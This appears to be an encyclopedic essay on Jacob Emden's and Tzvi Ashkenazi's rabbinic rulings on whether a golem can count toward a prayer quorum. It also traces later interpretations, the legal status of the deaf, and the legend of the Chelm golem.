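# Jacob Emden's golem responsum and its use in Jewish legal writing on AI

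## The Talmud's artificial man and Tzvi Ashkenazi's ruling on the prayer quorum

Jacob Emden's golem responsum is a short eighteenth-century legal text on whether an artificial man can count toward the quorum for Jewish public prayer. Emden (1697–1776), a German rabbi, ruled that it cannot, because it has no intelligence. His father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, had raised the question and answered it on other grounds, relying on a brief story in the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and legend that Babylonian scholars assembled by about the sixth century. Rabbis who write about robots and AI now cite the story and both rulings.

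Halakhah, Jewish religious law, develops largely through responsa, the written answers that rabbis give to legal questions. Emden's responsum on the golem, an artificial man whom a mystic makes from earth, is number 82 in the second volume of his collection She'ilat Yavetz. In traditional law, the prayer quorum, or minyan, is ten adult Jewish men. Without it, a congregation omits certain prayers, including Kaddish, a praise of God that mourners also recite, and Kedushah, the responsive "Holy, holy, holy". The sages of the Talmud tied the requirement to Leviticus 22:32, in which God is to be sanctified among the children of Israel.

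Rabbis had also argued over whether someone of lesser standing could be the tenth man long before the question was asked about a golem. In Sefaria's *Ohr Zarua, Volume I.196*, a passage from a thirteenth-century law code, Rabbi Joshua ben Levi allows a baby in its cradle to join nine others for the communal grace after meals, and he holds that nine men and a slave can join together as well.

Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718) is known as the Hakham Tzvi, after his book of responsa. He held posts in several cities and was for a time chief rabbi in Amsterdam. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025), which draws on a biography by the New York rabbi Yosie Levine, dates his golem responsum to 1712 and credits Ashkenazi with bringing the golem into Jewish law.

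Emden's authority came more from his books than from any office. Born in Altona, beside Hamburg, he served for a few years as rabbi of Emden, the town from which he took his name, then returned home to live as a private scholar with his own printing press. Later judges still rely on him. Eliezer Waldenberg, a leading authority of the twentieth century, built on Emden's view that people do not own their bodies when he ruled on the care of the dying. Menachem Jacobs recounts this in the same issue of a halakhic bulletin as Olam Hahalachah's *אדם הנברא בספר יצירה* (2025) ("A man created through Sefer Yetzirah").

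### Rava's man and the sages' calf

In the Talmud's tractate Sanhedrin, on folio 65b, Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He bases this on Isaiah 59:2, which says that sins separate people from God, and infers that nothing separates a person without sin from God's power to create. The Talmud then gives an example. In Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava "created a man and sent him to R. Zeira." Rabbi Zeira spoke to the man, who did not answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," Rabbi Zeira said. "Return to your dust!"

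The next lines concern two other sages, Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya. Every Sabbath eve they studied Sefer Yetzirah, the "Book of Formation", an early mystical work whose letter combinations were thought to give the power to create. A calf, already a third grown, came into being for them, and they ate it. Two folios later the sage Abaye sorts acts of magic into those that carry the death penalty, those that rabbis merely forbid and those that anyone may do, such as creating the calf. The two passages explain why later rabbis seldom treat making such creatures as a sin in itself. Grossman (2024) quotes them together in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*.

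Later commentators and editors added much of what readers now find in the story. The Aramaic has three words for the deed, *rava bara gavra*, "Rava created a man". The phrase "a golem, using forces of sanctity" in a widely used English edition is an editor's explanation. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, wrote that Rava worked through Sefer Yetzirah. Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator of about 1600, explained that the man was silent because Rava could not give him a neshamah, the higher human soul from which speech comes. The Talmud gives no reason for the man's destruction, and Tzvi Ashkenazi's ruling depends on supplying one.

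### Responsum 93

Tzvi Ashkenazi begins by asking whether "a man made using Sefer Yetzirah" counts toward the ten needed for Kaddish and Kedushah. He has two such men in mind: Rava's, and one that, according to family testimony, his own ancestor Elijah made while head of the rabbinical court of Chelm, in Poland. The case was therefore not hypothetical for him. *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (Leiman, 2007) distinguishes this Elijah Ba'al Shem from a namesake in Worms, noting that the two had different fathers and that each was buried in the city he had served.

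Ashkenazi cites, against counting the golem, the verse from Leviticus that God is to be sanctified among the children of Israel. A man made from earth is presumably not one of them, but Ashkenazi does not explain why. Later readers have supplied reasons that are not in the Hebrew at this point. The translator Noam Buckman, in Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?*, adds in brackets that the golem was not at Mount Sinai, and the Jewish Journal article says the golem doesn't count because no woman bore it.

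The argument for counting a golem begins with the second book of Samuel, which mentions five sons of Michal, the daughter of King Saul. Michal's sister Merab bore those sons, but the Talmud (Sanhedrin 19b) explains that Michal raised them, and concludes that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent. Tzvi Ashkenazi extends this principle to golems. He reasons that perhaps a person can become a parent by making a being as well as by raising a child, since "the handiwork of the righteous are themselves their progeny." A golem made by a righteous Jew would then belong to the children of Israel.

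This is a bold extension. Grossman suggests that the line about handiwork goes back to Rashi's comment on Genesis 6:9 that the chief offspring of the righteous are their good deeds. Rashi was praising conduct, but Tzvi Ashkenazi takes the "works" to include a body of clay. It is also unclear how far the rule about orphans extends. Halakhic authorities use it to read the word "son" in a contract as covering an adopted son. The nineteenth-century rabbi Shlomo Kluger suggested that raising an orphan might also fulfil the commandment to have children, but he conceded that it was still not the same as having a child. The contemporary Israeli rabbi Yaakov Ariel rules that it does not fulfil the commandment. An orphan is also already human before anyone takes him in, whereas a golem's humanity is in doubt.

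Still, Gershon Hanokh Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, accepted the argument in his discussion of whether a golem's corpse makes people ritually impure. He thought a perfectly righteous maker could produce a complete human being, who would count toward a minyan "and for all matters". In his view, Rava was great but not perfectly righteous, so the man he made was not a complete human being.

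Tzvi Ashkenazi decides the other way without refuting the argument from orphans. He argues from the fact that Rabbi Zeira killed the man by telling it to return to its dust. If the man could have completed a minyan, it would have been useful, and Rabbi Zeira would not have removed it from the world. Ashkenazi concludes that it could not complete a minyan.

### The womb rule

Between the premise about usefulness and the conclusion, Tzvi Ashkenazi says that the ban on bloodshed would not have covered Rava's man in any case. This rules out a shorter argument from the killing, that a pious sage does not commit murder and so the man he killed cannot have been human.

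His evidence is the wording of Genesis 9:6, usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed." In Hebrew, the words "by man" can also mean "in man". If they are attached to the first half of the verse, it refers to shedding the blood of a man within a man. Rabbis in Sanhedrin 57b had already read the verse this way to extend the ban on bloodshed for non-Jews to killing a fetus. Tzvi Ashkenazi argues from the same reading that a killer is liable for bloodshed only if the victim took shape inside a human, which Rava's man did not. He grants in passing that the verse has other interpretations.

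The exclusion of anyone not formed in a womb appears to be Ashkenazi's own. According to Grossman, Leiner and, more recently, the Israeli authority Asher Weiss both say they find no trace of such a rule in the Talmud, the Midrash or the early medieval authorities. Their objection matters a good deal to whether destroying an artificial person would be murder, but it has little effect on the ruling on prayer. Without the womb rule, the shorter argument still keeps the golem out of the minyan, because if Rabbi Zeira was no murderer, the man he destroyed was not human and so does not count.

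Summaries of the responsum tend to miss this point. According to the Jewish Journal article, Tzvi Ashkenazi reasoned that because nobody considered Rabbi Zeira a murderer, the creature had never been fully human. The womb rule blocks that inference. The article also quotes Levine's gloss that the golem was "little more than a soulless brute." In the text of number 93, Tzvi Ashkenazi mentions the law of murder to set it aside, says nothing about a soul, and concludes only that the golem does not count toward the ten required for certain prayers.

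### What the ruling leaves open

Grossman points out that the ruling does not explain whether the golem is unfit because it is not a Jew or because it is not a human being, since it rests on Rabbi Zeira's behaviour rather than on a stated reason. A writer in The Jewish Link (2025) is impatient with the whole inquiry and considers it obvious that a golem cannot count, because it is neither a person nor a Jew. The difference between these reasons matters because a being excluded only as a non-Jew might have many other human rights and duties, and one could ask whether it could convert.

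The sources contain hints both ways on whether a golem is legally human. Olam Hahalachah argues that Tzvi Ashkenazi must have assumed it was human, since nobody would wonder whether to count a mere piece of flesh toward the quorum, and that he doubted only whether it was an Israelite. The bulletin contrasts him with Isaiah Horowitz, a kabbalist who died in 1630 and who seems to have been the first to assign such creatures a legal status. Horowitz wanted to clear Joseph's brothers of the charge that they ate flesh from living animals. He proposed that they might have made the animals with Sefer Yetzirah, and that an animal that was never born needs no ritual slaughter. On that view, a man made this way would not legally be a man either. The womb rule also suggests this, though it covers only murder.

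Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, a Hasidic thinker of the later nineteenth century, suggested a third reason that a golem might be unfit for the quorum. Even if the argument from handiwork succeeds and the golem is both human and Jewish, the commandments do not bind it, since it has no lasting soul to receive reward or punishment in the world to come. Ashkenazi's responsum, number 93, does not rule this out.

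The premise about usefulness is weaker than the rest. It works only if Rabbi Zeira had no other motive for destroying the man, and Haim Yosef David Azulai, an eighteenth-century scholar from Jerusalem, replied that Rabbi Zeira may have feared the creature would do harm. The premise also generalizes from one artificial man, who could not talk. Even if he was useless for prayer, a more capable one might not be, which is roughly Leiner's position.

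### The proof from Rabbi Eliezer's slave

Other scholars liked the conclusion but looked for firmer support. The best-known attempt uses an incident in Berakhot 47b, which also appears in Gittin 38b. Rabbi Eliezer came into a synagogue, did not find ten men, and freed his slave to complete the number. Freeing a slave breaks the instruction in Leviticus to keep such slaves permanently, but the Talmud answers that a religious duty owed by the public overrides that instruction. The argument is that Rabbi Eliezer, a master of mystical arts, could have made a golem, so he would not have needed to free his slave if a golem counted.

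Weinbach (2005), in *Berachos 44*, gives the argument without naming an author. Klapper (2022), in *Machine Will Do and Machine Will Learn*, remembers hearing it as a teenager in a convention lecture on AI, along with the answer that making a golem for the purpose would have been arrogant. Olam Hahalachah quotes a much older source, Azulai's *Birkei Yosef*, a commentary on the standard code of Jewish law. Azulai says there that he saw the proof in a letter by Rabbi Leib Katz, whose father wrote the seventeenth-century responsa *Sha'ar Ephraim*. Katz is the earliest person credited with the argument in these sources.

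Azulai did not accept the proof. He wrote that Rabbi Eliezer might have declined to make a golem out of piety, and Klapper's word "arrogant" may be a recollection of this reply. The preparation might also take too long when nine men are waiting to pray. Azulai's last and most fundamental reply drew on Nissim of Girona, a fourteenth-century Talmudist, who had explained that the Torah objects to freeing a slave as a gift. An owner who frees a slave to fulfil a religious duty serves his own need, as though the slave had paid his price. On this view, Rabbi Eliezer broke no rule by freeing his slave and had no reason to prefer a golem, so nothing about golems can be inferred from his choice.

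Olam Hahalachah adds two problems with the timing. According to one medieval account, the incident took place on a Sabbath, when making a man might violate the ban on building. Solomon ibn Adret, the leading rabbi of Barcelona around 1300, held that Sefer Yetzirah produces animals and people only on a Friday, the day on which God made them in Genesis. He was explaining why Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya made their calf on Sabbath eves and never on other days, such as the eve of a festival.

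Baruch Frankel-Thumim, a rabbi of the generation after Azulai, wrote a similar proof in the margin of his copy of Tzvi Ashkenazi's responsa. In an old rabbinic retelling of Genesis, Joseph's brothers want to swear one another to secrecy about selling him. The oath needs ten, but Reuben and Benjamin are away and only nine brothers are present, so they include God as the tenth. According to Horowitz, these brothers knew Sefer Yetzirah, so they too could have made a tenth man. That they did not suggests that such a man would not have counted. This proof fails under the same Friday rule, because the brothers may have sworn the oath on another day.

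Like Tzvi Ashkenazi, all of these arguments infer that a golem cannot count toward a quorum from the fact that someone who could have used one did not. Each could be answered by suggesting that the person had some other reason.

### Cordovero and the addendum

Tzvi Ashkenazi seems to have wanted further support for his ruling. The text of responsum 93 on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, ends at his signature, but Grossman reports a later addendum, citing a volume printed in Brooklyn in the 1990s. In it Tzvi Ashkenazi notes a passage by Moses Cordovero, the sixteenth-century kabbalist of Safed, who thought it preposterous that a person could draw a soul down from above into a new body. Kabbalists distinguish several levels of soul, and Cordovero concluded that Rava's man had none of them: "neither neshamah nor nefesh nor ruah, but mere life", something close to the life of an animal.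 Tzvi Ashkenazi took this as support for excluding the golem from the minyan.

The responsum infers that the creature is unfit from what Rabbi Zeira did, whereas the addendum relies on Cordovero's description of what the creature is. That description suggests the creature is excluded more because it isn't human than because it isn't Jewish. It also makes Tzvi Ashkenazi's original doubt harder to explain. Yehuda Assad, a nineteenth-century Hungarian rabbi, observed that some authorities refuse to count even a sleeping man among the ten, because the soul departs in sleep. They would hardly have been in doubt about a man with no soul at all. Assad inferred that Ashkenazi must have followed the majority, who do count a sleeping man.

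The *Mishnah Berurah*, Israel Meir Kagan's guide to daily practice, which many Orthodox Jews follow, refers to Ashkenazi's ruling (responsum 93) in its section on the minyan, at 55:4 (Biberfeld 2020, *A Made Man*). Emden agreed with the ruling, but he thought his father didn't need to puzzle over Rabbi Zeira's motives to reach it.

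## Emden's argument that a golem has no intelligence

Emden reached his father's conclusion by comparing the golem with people whom the law excludes from the minyan. A heresh, a person of unsound mind and a minor are all human, yet none of them counts toward the ten. A golem cannot rank higher than they do, so, as Biberfeld summarises the argument, it clearly does not count either. The comparison makes Tzvi Ashkenazi's question about the children of Israel unnecessary, because even if a golem were an Israelite, it could be one of those who do not count.

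The responsum also contains, as an aside, the story of the golem of Chelm, which Leiman translated. Emden printed the collection himself in Altona, in two volumes that an auction listing by Kestenbaum (2008), *She'eloth Ya'avetz*, dates to 1739 and 1770. The second volume, which contains the golem responsum, therefore came out about fifty years after his father's death.

### The heresh and the golem

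The Mishnah, the early law code on which the Talmud comments, defines a heresh as someone who neither hears nor speaks. The word names an ancient legal category and does not describe deaf people today. The Talmud groups the heresh with the other two because they are "not mentally competent," as quoted on the website Talmudology. None of the three had to make the pilgrimages to Jerusalem. They could not write a bill of divorce, and they could slaughter animals only under supervision. But a heresh could marry or divorce by making signs, as the Schechter Institute notes, and according to a passage in the tractate Yevamot, the heresh has a weak intelligence.

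Emden builds on that phrase to argue that Rava's man "had no intelligence at all" (Grossman's translation). His evidence is that Rabbi Zeira talked to the man and got no reply. This places the golem below the heresh, who has at least a weak intelligence.

In *Birkei Yosef*, Azulai makes a more modest argument. Even if Rava's man was human, its inability to speak gave it the status of a heresh, and the standard code of Jewish law does not count a heresh toward the minyan. Either argument is enough to exclude a golem from the minyan. Emden's has wider consequences, because a creature with less intelligence than any human being considered in Jewish law begins to resemble an animal.

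### The errand

Emden then noted that Rava's man seemed to have heard and understood an instruction, since Rava sent it to Rabbi Zeira and it arrived. Someone who hears but cannot speak is not a heresh in the Mishnah's sense, and the law treats such a person as fully competent. If Rava's man was merely mute, nothing about its mind could be inferred from its silence, and the comparison with the heresh would fail.

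Emden answers that the golem did not hear. If it had really been able to hear, it would also have had the capacity for speech, which "would not have been impossible for him." The golem only followed gestures, like a dog trained to go on errands and carry things to and from someone else.

The claim about hearing is the weakest step. Emden has just cited the law's rule for people who hear but do not speak, so he can hardly mean that hearing always leads to speech. Perhaps he means that mute people have the capacity for speech but some injury blocks it, whereas nothing would have blocked it in a man Rava had just made. But this assumes that Rava made the rest of the body without a fault, and he might have made working ears and still failed with the tongue.

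Emden compares the man to a dog that fetches things. Such a dog understands something, so "no intelligence at all" cannot mean that the man had no mental life. Grossman paraphrases Emden's view as "merely animal-level intelligence". Emden is probably denying that the golem has da'at, the understanding a person must have to be held legally responsible for their acts. A competent adult has da'at, but a dog does not. The comparison also assumes that Rava had trained his man, which the Talmud does not suggest.

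### What changes between father and son

Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, inferred his answer in *Chakham Tzvi* from the fact that Rabbi Zeira destroyed the man. Emden relies only on the failed conversation before the killing. Azulai's reply to Ashkenazi, that Rabbi Zeira may have feared the creature would do harm, therefore does not apply to Emden's argument. Emden also explains why a golem is excluded, which his father's ruling does not.

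Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, asked about men made through Sefer Yetzirah in general, and his proof, if it holds, covers all of them. Emden's argument covers only a golem without intelligence, and he infers the lack of intelligence from the behaviour of one golem on one occasion. Grossman observes that Emden does not absolutely rule out that people could create a fully sentient being, whereas Cordovero did. If Rava's man had answered Rabbi Zeira, Emden's argument would not have excluded it from the minyan, and his father's doubt about whether it belonged to Israel would still have needed an answer.

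### Other explanations of the silence

Well over a century before Emden's volume appeared, Samuel Eidels attributed the silence of Rava's man to the lack of a neshamah. He thought Rava had given the man only the spirit of life that animals also have. He based the distinction between human and animal spirits on Ecclesiastes 3:21, where the human spirit goes up and the animal's goes down. Eidels treated speech as the power of the higher soul, while Emden treated it as evidence of a mind. A talking golem would therefore be more awkward for Eidels, who would have to say either that it had a neshamah or that its talk was not really speech.

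Leiner thought that only a perfectly righteous person could make a full human being. His examples of such people were the four who, according to the Talmud, died only because of the serpent's counsel in Eden and not for any sin of their own. He used speech as the test of a full human being because the ancient Aramaic translation of Genesis 2:7 has "a spirit that speaks" where the Hebrew has "a living being". Since Rava's man did not speak, Leiner regarded it as "a beast in human form" and thought it permissible to kill.

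He had to explain why the same reasoning does not turn people who cannot speak into animals. He answered that they have the essential capacity for speech but something prevents them from using it. In a phrase he borrowed from the Talmud, such a person's "mouth hurts him." Rava's man lacked the capacity. Emden's remark about hearing seems to require this distinction, but Rabbi Zeira would have seen no difference between a silent man who had the capacity and one who lacked it.

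Tzadok ha-Kohen disputed Emden's inference and ranked the golem above the heresh, not below. In a journal of matters revealed to him in dreams, he asked why the law connects deafness with a lack of intelligence, and gave two explanations. A person deaf from birth cannot learn from others, so the intelligence never develops. A person who becomes deaf later has presumably suffered some deficiency in the brain. Neither explanation applies to Rava's man, because Rava made it as an adult, with no childhood in which to fall behind and no earlier health to lose. It may therefore have been fully intelligent although it could neither hear nor speak.

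This is a good objection because it shows that Emden's conclusion does not follow even if the old assumptions about deafness are granted. It removes silence as a reason for thinking that the golem lacked intelligence, though it does not prove that the golem was intelligent.

Tzadok explained the silence of Rava's man with a doctrine about souls. He held that only Jews have a soul that is "a portion from God above", and that true speech comes from it. In his view, other people's talk was more like the chirping of birds and came from the forces of impurity. Rava's man had neither source of speech, because Rava had formed it in holiness, which cut it off from the forces of impurity, but could not give it the holy soul. The argument about deafness does not depend on this doctrine.

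Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after his books, did not use kabbalistic terms. In his view, a being made through Sefer Yetzirah apparently lacks all the rights of a Jew and "likely" lacks those of a human being as well. He did not base the second conclusion on the creature's silence. Biberfeld also cites him for the view that an animal made through Sefer Yetzirah might still need ritual slaughter, because the Torah's rules about animals apply to anything with an animal's form. The two opinions are consistent only if human form counts for less in determining a creature's legal status than animal form does.

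### Bleich's four views and Grossman's

In excerpts from *Cloning: Homologous Reproduction and Jewish Law* (1998) on a Sefaria class sheet, J. David Bleich, an American authority on Jewish law, counts "four distinct views" of a golem's status. He attributes the first, which treats a golem as a brute animal, to Emden, the kabbalistic work *Hesed le-Avraham* and "possibly" Tzvi Ashkenazi. The second, held by Tzadok, is that a golem is human in every sense. The third, held by Eidels and Leiner, is that it is human only if it can speak. The fourth, from the twentieth-century Talmudist Joseph Rosen's *Tzofnat Pa'aneah*, is that it does not have the status of a living creature.

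Grossman also arrives at four views, but they differ from Bleich's. He asks whether such creatures have souls and sentience, while Bleich asks about their legal status.

| Authority | Bleich | Grossman |
|---|---|---|
| Emden | Same status as a brute animal | Animal-level intelligence in Rava's man |
| Tzvi Ashkenazi | Possibly the same as a brute animal | Human and perhaps Jewish, as a possibility he considers |
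| Tzadok | Human in every sense | Human, with the kind of soul he ascribed to non-Jews |
| Eidels | Human only if it can speak | No neshamah in Rava's man |
| Leiner | Human only if it can speak | Not fully human here, but a righteous enough maker could produce a full human being |
| Cordovero | Not in the list | Animal life only; a human soul is impossible |
| Rosen | Not a living creature | Not in the list |

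Grossman and Bleich read Tzvi Ashkenazi in almost opposite ways. Grossman is thinking of the question Tzvi Ashkenazi opened with, since nobody would ask whether an animal could join a minyan. Bleich's "possibly" better fits Tzvi Ashkenazi's final position, when he took the womb rule for granted and later cited Cordovero in support.

Bleich and Grossman also read Tzadok differently, though on both readings Rava's man cannot be counted in a minyan. Bleich thinks that Tzadok "seems to accept" the argument from the handiwork of the righteous, which would make Rava's man a Jew, though one without a soul to reward or punish. Grossman takes that passage as a concession for the sake of argument that even if the man were a Jew, the commandments would not bind it. On this reading, Tzadok himself holds that it had the status of a non-Jew. Grossman's reading fits better with the theory of speech, in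 which Rava's man lacks the soul that sets Jews apart.

Bleich attributes more to Emden than the lines in Grossman's translation contain. In those lines, Emden compares the golem's behaviour to a trained dog's only to describe how it carried out an errand. Grossman's article attributes the phrase about a beast in human form to Leiner. Concluding from an animal's intelligence that the golem has an animal's legal status takes a further step, though a short one, because a human being with very little understanding remains human in law, as Emden says at the start of his argument.

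### What happened to the heresh

A century before Emden's volume appeared, a human case had already cast doubt on the link between speech and intelligence. Sefaria's *The Status of the Deaf in Jewish Law* translates a ruling by Menachem Mendel Krochmal (1600–1661), a rabbi in Moravia. Krochmal remembered a tailor in Krakow who neither heard nor spoke. The tailor sold the clothes he made, and he sued people and defended himself against suits in the rabbinical court. Many townspeople understood his gestures. Krochmal thought him very intelligent but still classed him as a heresh, because the law does not distinguish between one heresh and another.

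Jacob Hagiz (1620–1674), who lived in Morocco and Jerusalem, also knew a deaf tailor. The man came from a priestly family, followed the service in a prayer book when others gestured to him, and raised his hands with the priests for the blessing. Hagiz concluded that a heresh lacks only hearing, and fails to learn only because he cannot hear other people. "Why should he be considered like an animal?" he asked. Both tailors followed gestures, behaviour that Emden attributed to training, but they also ran businesses, so their behaviour was clearly different from a dog's.

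Krochmal's ruling creates a further problem for Emden. If a clever tailor remains a heresh, then the status does not depend on each person's intelligence, and it is unclear what ranking a golem lower on the same scale would mean. Some modern authorities go further. In a Hebrew article of 1998–99 on the status of the heresh, the Israeli rabbi Elisha Anchelovich quotes one of them, Zalman Nehemiah Goldberg, who argued that a person who loses hearing and speech becomes a heresh at once, although his mind may be as clear as it was the day before. Goldberg concluded that the rule must be a decree of the Torah. If he is right, Emden's comparison of intelligence has no legal basis. Azulai's simpler argument would still hold, provided that Rava's man was human and could not hear. Anchelovich prefers to think that people who suddenly lose both faculties have usually suffered brain damage, and that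 one can test for it.

In the nineteenth century, schools for the deaf made it harder to avoid the question of whether learned behavior shows understanding. The Hungarian rabbi Moshe Schick (1805–1879) called what their pupils had learned "like the act of a monkey", produced by habit and teaching without free understanding. Emden had explained his golem's behavior in the same way, but compared it to a dog. Any performance, however good, could be the product of training, so someone who offers this explanation needs a separate reason to think that understanding is absent. Anchelovich objects that a person who writes down what he wants has shown will and intention, and that nobody can call this a monkey's trick in the ordinary sense.

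Simcha Bunim Sofer of Pressburg recorded that his father visited the school for the deaf in Vienna at the staff's invitation. The pupils astonished him, and he began to doubt whether the old exemption from the commandments still held. Sofer seemed to recall that his father had asked the teachers to put tefillin, the leather boxes worn at weekday prayer, on their pupils. In Germany, Esriel Hildesheimer (1820–1899) thought the answer depended on whether the mind of a heresh was really damaged or was normal "like a hidden treasure."

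At first the change did little to weaken the link between speech and competence. Chaim Halberstam (1793–1876) gave full legal status to people who could speak a little, even inarticulately, which helped only those whom a school had taught to speak. The preference for spoken language also lasted a long time outside rabbinic circles. Benjamin Lau quotes a 1966 encyclopedia entry by Avraham Chelyuk, the physician who founded the school for the deaf in Haifa. Chelyuk wrote that no one still disputed that only the oral method could develop a natural language. Anchelovich, writing three decades later, cites research showing that signing uses the same parts of the brain as spoken language, and argues that a deaf person who signs is competent.

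Halakhic authorities disagree about the legal conclusion. Yitzchak Herzog (1888–1959) held that modern education is a complete remedy that takes deaf people out of the old category, or at least makes it doubtful that they belong there. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach (1910–1995) found it extremely hard to decide a matter that great scholars had disputed, and just as hard to exclude deaf people from the commandments. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham argues in *A Wise Deaf Person* that the old law no longer applies because deaf people can now learn to speak and understand. The remaining disagreement is about the law, since Hagiz was right on the facts and deaf people are fully competent.

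Emden's conclusion that a golem does not count toward the ten can still hold, because minors and people of unsound mind still do not count, and a creature without da'at would rank no higher than they do. But the golem's silence is weaker evidence that it lacks da'at. Teachers learned what deaf pupils could understand by giving them a language, which took years, whereas Rabbi Zeira returned Rava's man to dust when it did not answer him.

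Anchelovich's own account of da'at partly supports Emden, however. He thinks the word refers more to the ability to act responsibly than to cleverness, and he points out that Maimonides, the medieval codifier, disqualified even a wise child as a witness. In his view, people acquire this ability through daily communication with others as they grow up. A newly made man would have had no such upbringing, so it would lack da'at however sound its brain. Tzadok relied on the fact that Rava made the man as an adult, but on this account that fact would count against its having da'at.

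## The golem of Chelm: Emden's story and its use as a warning

As an aside in his responsum on the minyan, Emden tells a story he heard "from my father's holy mouth", in Leiman's translation, about the golem that their ancestor Eliyahu Ba'al Shem made in Chelm. Eliyahu saw the golem "growing larger and larger" and feared that it would destroy the universe. As he pulled the holy name of God from its forehead, the golem injured him and left a scar on his face. It then returned to dust.

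Emden does not explain why Eliyahu made the golem or why it grew. He reports no disobedience by the golem. Eliyahu tried to stop it because he feared what might happen, and the only harm Emden reports is the injury Eliyahu suffered in the attempt. It is unclear whether the golem fought back or merely scraped him as it came down.

### Earlier versions

Emden's father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, wrote down almost none of this. *Chakham Tzvi 93* mentions the Chelm golem in a single clause and does not mention the growth, the fear or the scar. Ashkenazi may have known the ending and omitted it because it had no bearing on his question about the quorum. But only Emden reports that his father told the story this way.

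Other people had written about Eliyahu's golem independently of the family. An anonymous Polish kabbalist heard "from several respectable persons" that a Rabbi Eliyahu, who had lived "close to our time", made a creature that did hard work for him for a long time. The word *emet*, "truth", hung from its neck. Eventually Eliyahu removed the word "for a certain reason", and the creature turned to dust. The Wikipedia article *Golem* quotes the report and dates it to about 1730–1750. A date around 1630 also circulates and fits better, because Eliyahu died in 1583 and a writer in 1730 would not have described that as close to the present. If the earlier date is right, the oldest surviving version of the story describes a useful servant and does not explain why Eliyahu unmade it.

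The danger is explicit in a 1674 letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, which Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* quotes at length. Arnold wrote that Polish Jews shaped a man from clay and spoke the name of God over it. The figure could not talk, but it understood speech and did the housework. Its makers wrote *emet* on its forehead. The figure began small and grew every day until it was larger than anyone in the house and a threat to them all. The makers then rubbed out the first letter, leaving *met*, "dead", and the figure collapsed into mud.

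A certain "Rabbi Elias" let his golem grow so tall that he could no longer reach the letter on its forehead. He ordered it to take off his shoes so that he could erase the letter when it bent down. He succeeded, but the mud fell on him and crushed him.

Arnold's golem obeys the rabbi to the end. It bends down when he tells it to, turns back into mud, and kills him by its weight. The danger comes from its size and the rabbi's delay, so only "enormous" fits this version in the Wikipedia article's description of the Chelm golem as "enormous and uncooperative." Arnold also describes the golem as mute but able to understand speech, which is awkward for Emden's legal argument because it depends on the claim that Rava's man could not hear. Emden does not say whether his ancestor's golem could hear.

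The historian Hillel Kieval, cited by Culture.pl, dates the idea that golems are dangerous to the seventeenth century. According to Moshe Idel, in *Golems and God*, the legends of that century were also the first to emphasize golems' practical uses. The two ideas therefore seem to have emerged at about the same time.

Older instructions for making a golem describe a way to destroy it without touching it, which is easier than having to reach its forehead, as Eliyahu did. In *Three Golems I Have Known*, Dauber (2023) quotes a thirteenth-century commentary on Sefer Yetzirah in which the maker walks around the buried figure 442 times, reciting alphabets. To destroy it, he walks backward and recites them in reverse, and the creature sinks into the ground.

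### When Emden printed the story

The story is often dated to 1748. The Wikipedia article attributes Emden's words to his autobiography, *Megillat Sefer*, which it dates to that year. But the passage it quotes is Leiman's translation from She'ilat Yavetz 2:82, and that volume did not yet exist in 1748. According to Genazym's auction listing, *Responsa She'elas Yaabetz by Rabbi Yaakov Emden*, the two title pages give the years printing began, 1739 and 1759. Emden finished the first volume by 1749. The second contains responsa from as late as 1770, and Kestenbaum dates the volume to that year. Responsum 82 was therefore printed between 1759 and about 1770, although Emden may have written it earlier.

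The usual citation seems to combine the text of the responsum with the title of Emden's autobiography, *Megillat Sefer*, and the date of *Birat Migdal Oz*, which he printed in Altona in 1748. In his notes, Leiman lists parallel passages in both books and a third in *Mitpahat Sefarim*, Emden's 1768 critical study of the Zohar, the central work of Kabbalah. *Megillat Sefer* was not published until 1896, in Warsaw. Grossman cites the responsum correctly but places it about half a century before Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". This again fits 1748 better than the year the second volume was printed.

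Emden evidently cared about the story, since he returned to it over at least twenty years, but his retellings are not independent evidence for it. Culture.pl places his father's telling around 1700, when Emden was about three. He could easily have heard it later, since he was about twenty when his father died, but his memories of his father go back improbably far. In the preface to the first volume, he recalls asking his father about his signature while still "a baby in the arms" of his father. Arnold's letter is better evidence that Emden did not invent the legend, because Arnold wrote it more than twenty years before Emden was born.

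### Which Eliyahu

Ba'al Shem means "master of the name", a title for someone who knows the secret names of God and can work wonders with them. Eliyahu was more plausibly born around 1520, as some accounts say, than in 1550, the year given in Jewish Encyclopedia's *Elijah Ba'al Shem of Chelm*. That article has him enter the academy of Solomon Luria, one of the great Polish Talmudists, in about 1565 and then serve as rabbi of Chelm until his death. But the best evidence for his career is that in 1564 he joined Luria and other leading rabbis in permitting an *agunah*, a woman whom the law holds bound to an absent husband, to remarry. By the article's dates, he would have been fourteen and not yet Luria's student.

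Elijah of Chelm was a more distant ancestor than some translations suggest by calling him a "grandfather". His great-granddaughter married Ephraim ha-Kohen, who was Tzvi Ashkenazi's grandfather and the father of Leib Katz, the scholar who offered the proof from Rabbi Eliezer's slave. The family tradition could therefore have grown over about five generations.

Some writers say that Eliyahu was a pupil of Judah Loew, the sixteenth-century rabbi known as the Maharal of Prague, and so connect the Chelm golem with the more famous one of Prague. Leiman argues that they have confused the rabbi of Chelm with his namesake in Worms, Eliyahu Loanz (1564–1636). Loanz did study with the Maharal, but nobody credited him with a golem. The dates alone are nearly enough to show that they were different men, since Loanz was born the year the rabbi of Chelm signed the ruling about the *agunah*.

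Leiman traces the mistake to *Seder ha-Dorot*, a chronicle by Yehiel Heilprin, who died in 1746. Heilprin's entry describes an Eliyahu Ba'al Shem who headed the rabbinical court "of Chelm in Worms" and created a man with divine names. An 1883 introduction to one of Loanz's books repeated the error, a 1905 commentator relied on the introduction, and a 1997 article relied on the commentator. Leiman allows that the rabbi of Chelm may have made a golem, but finds no evidence that he was ever in Prague.

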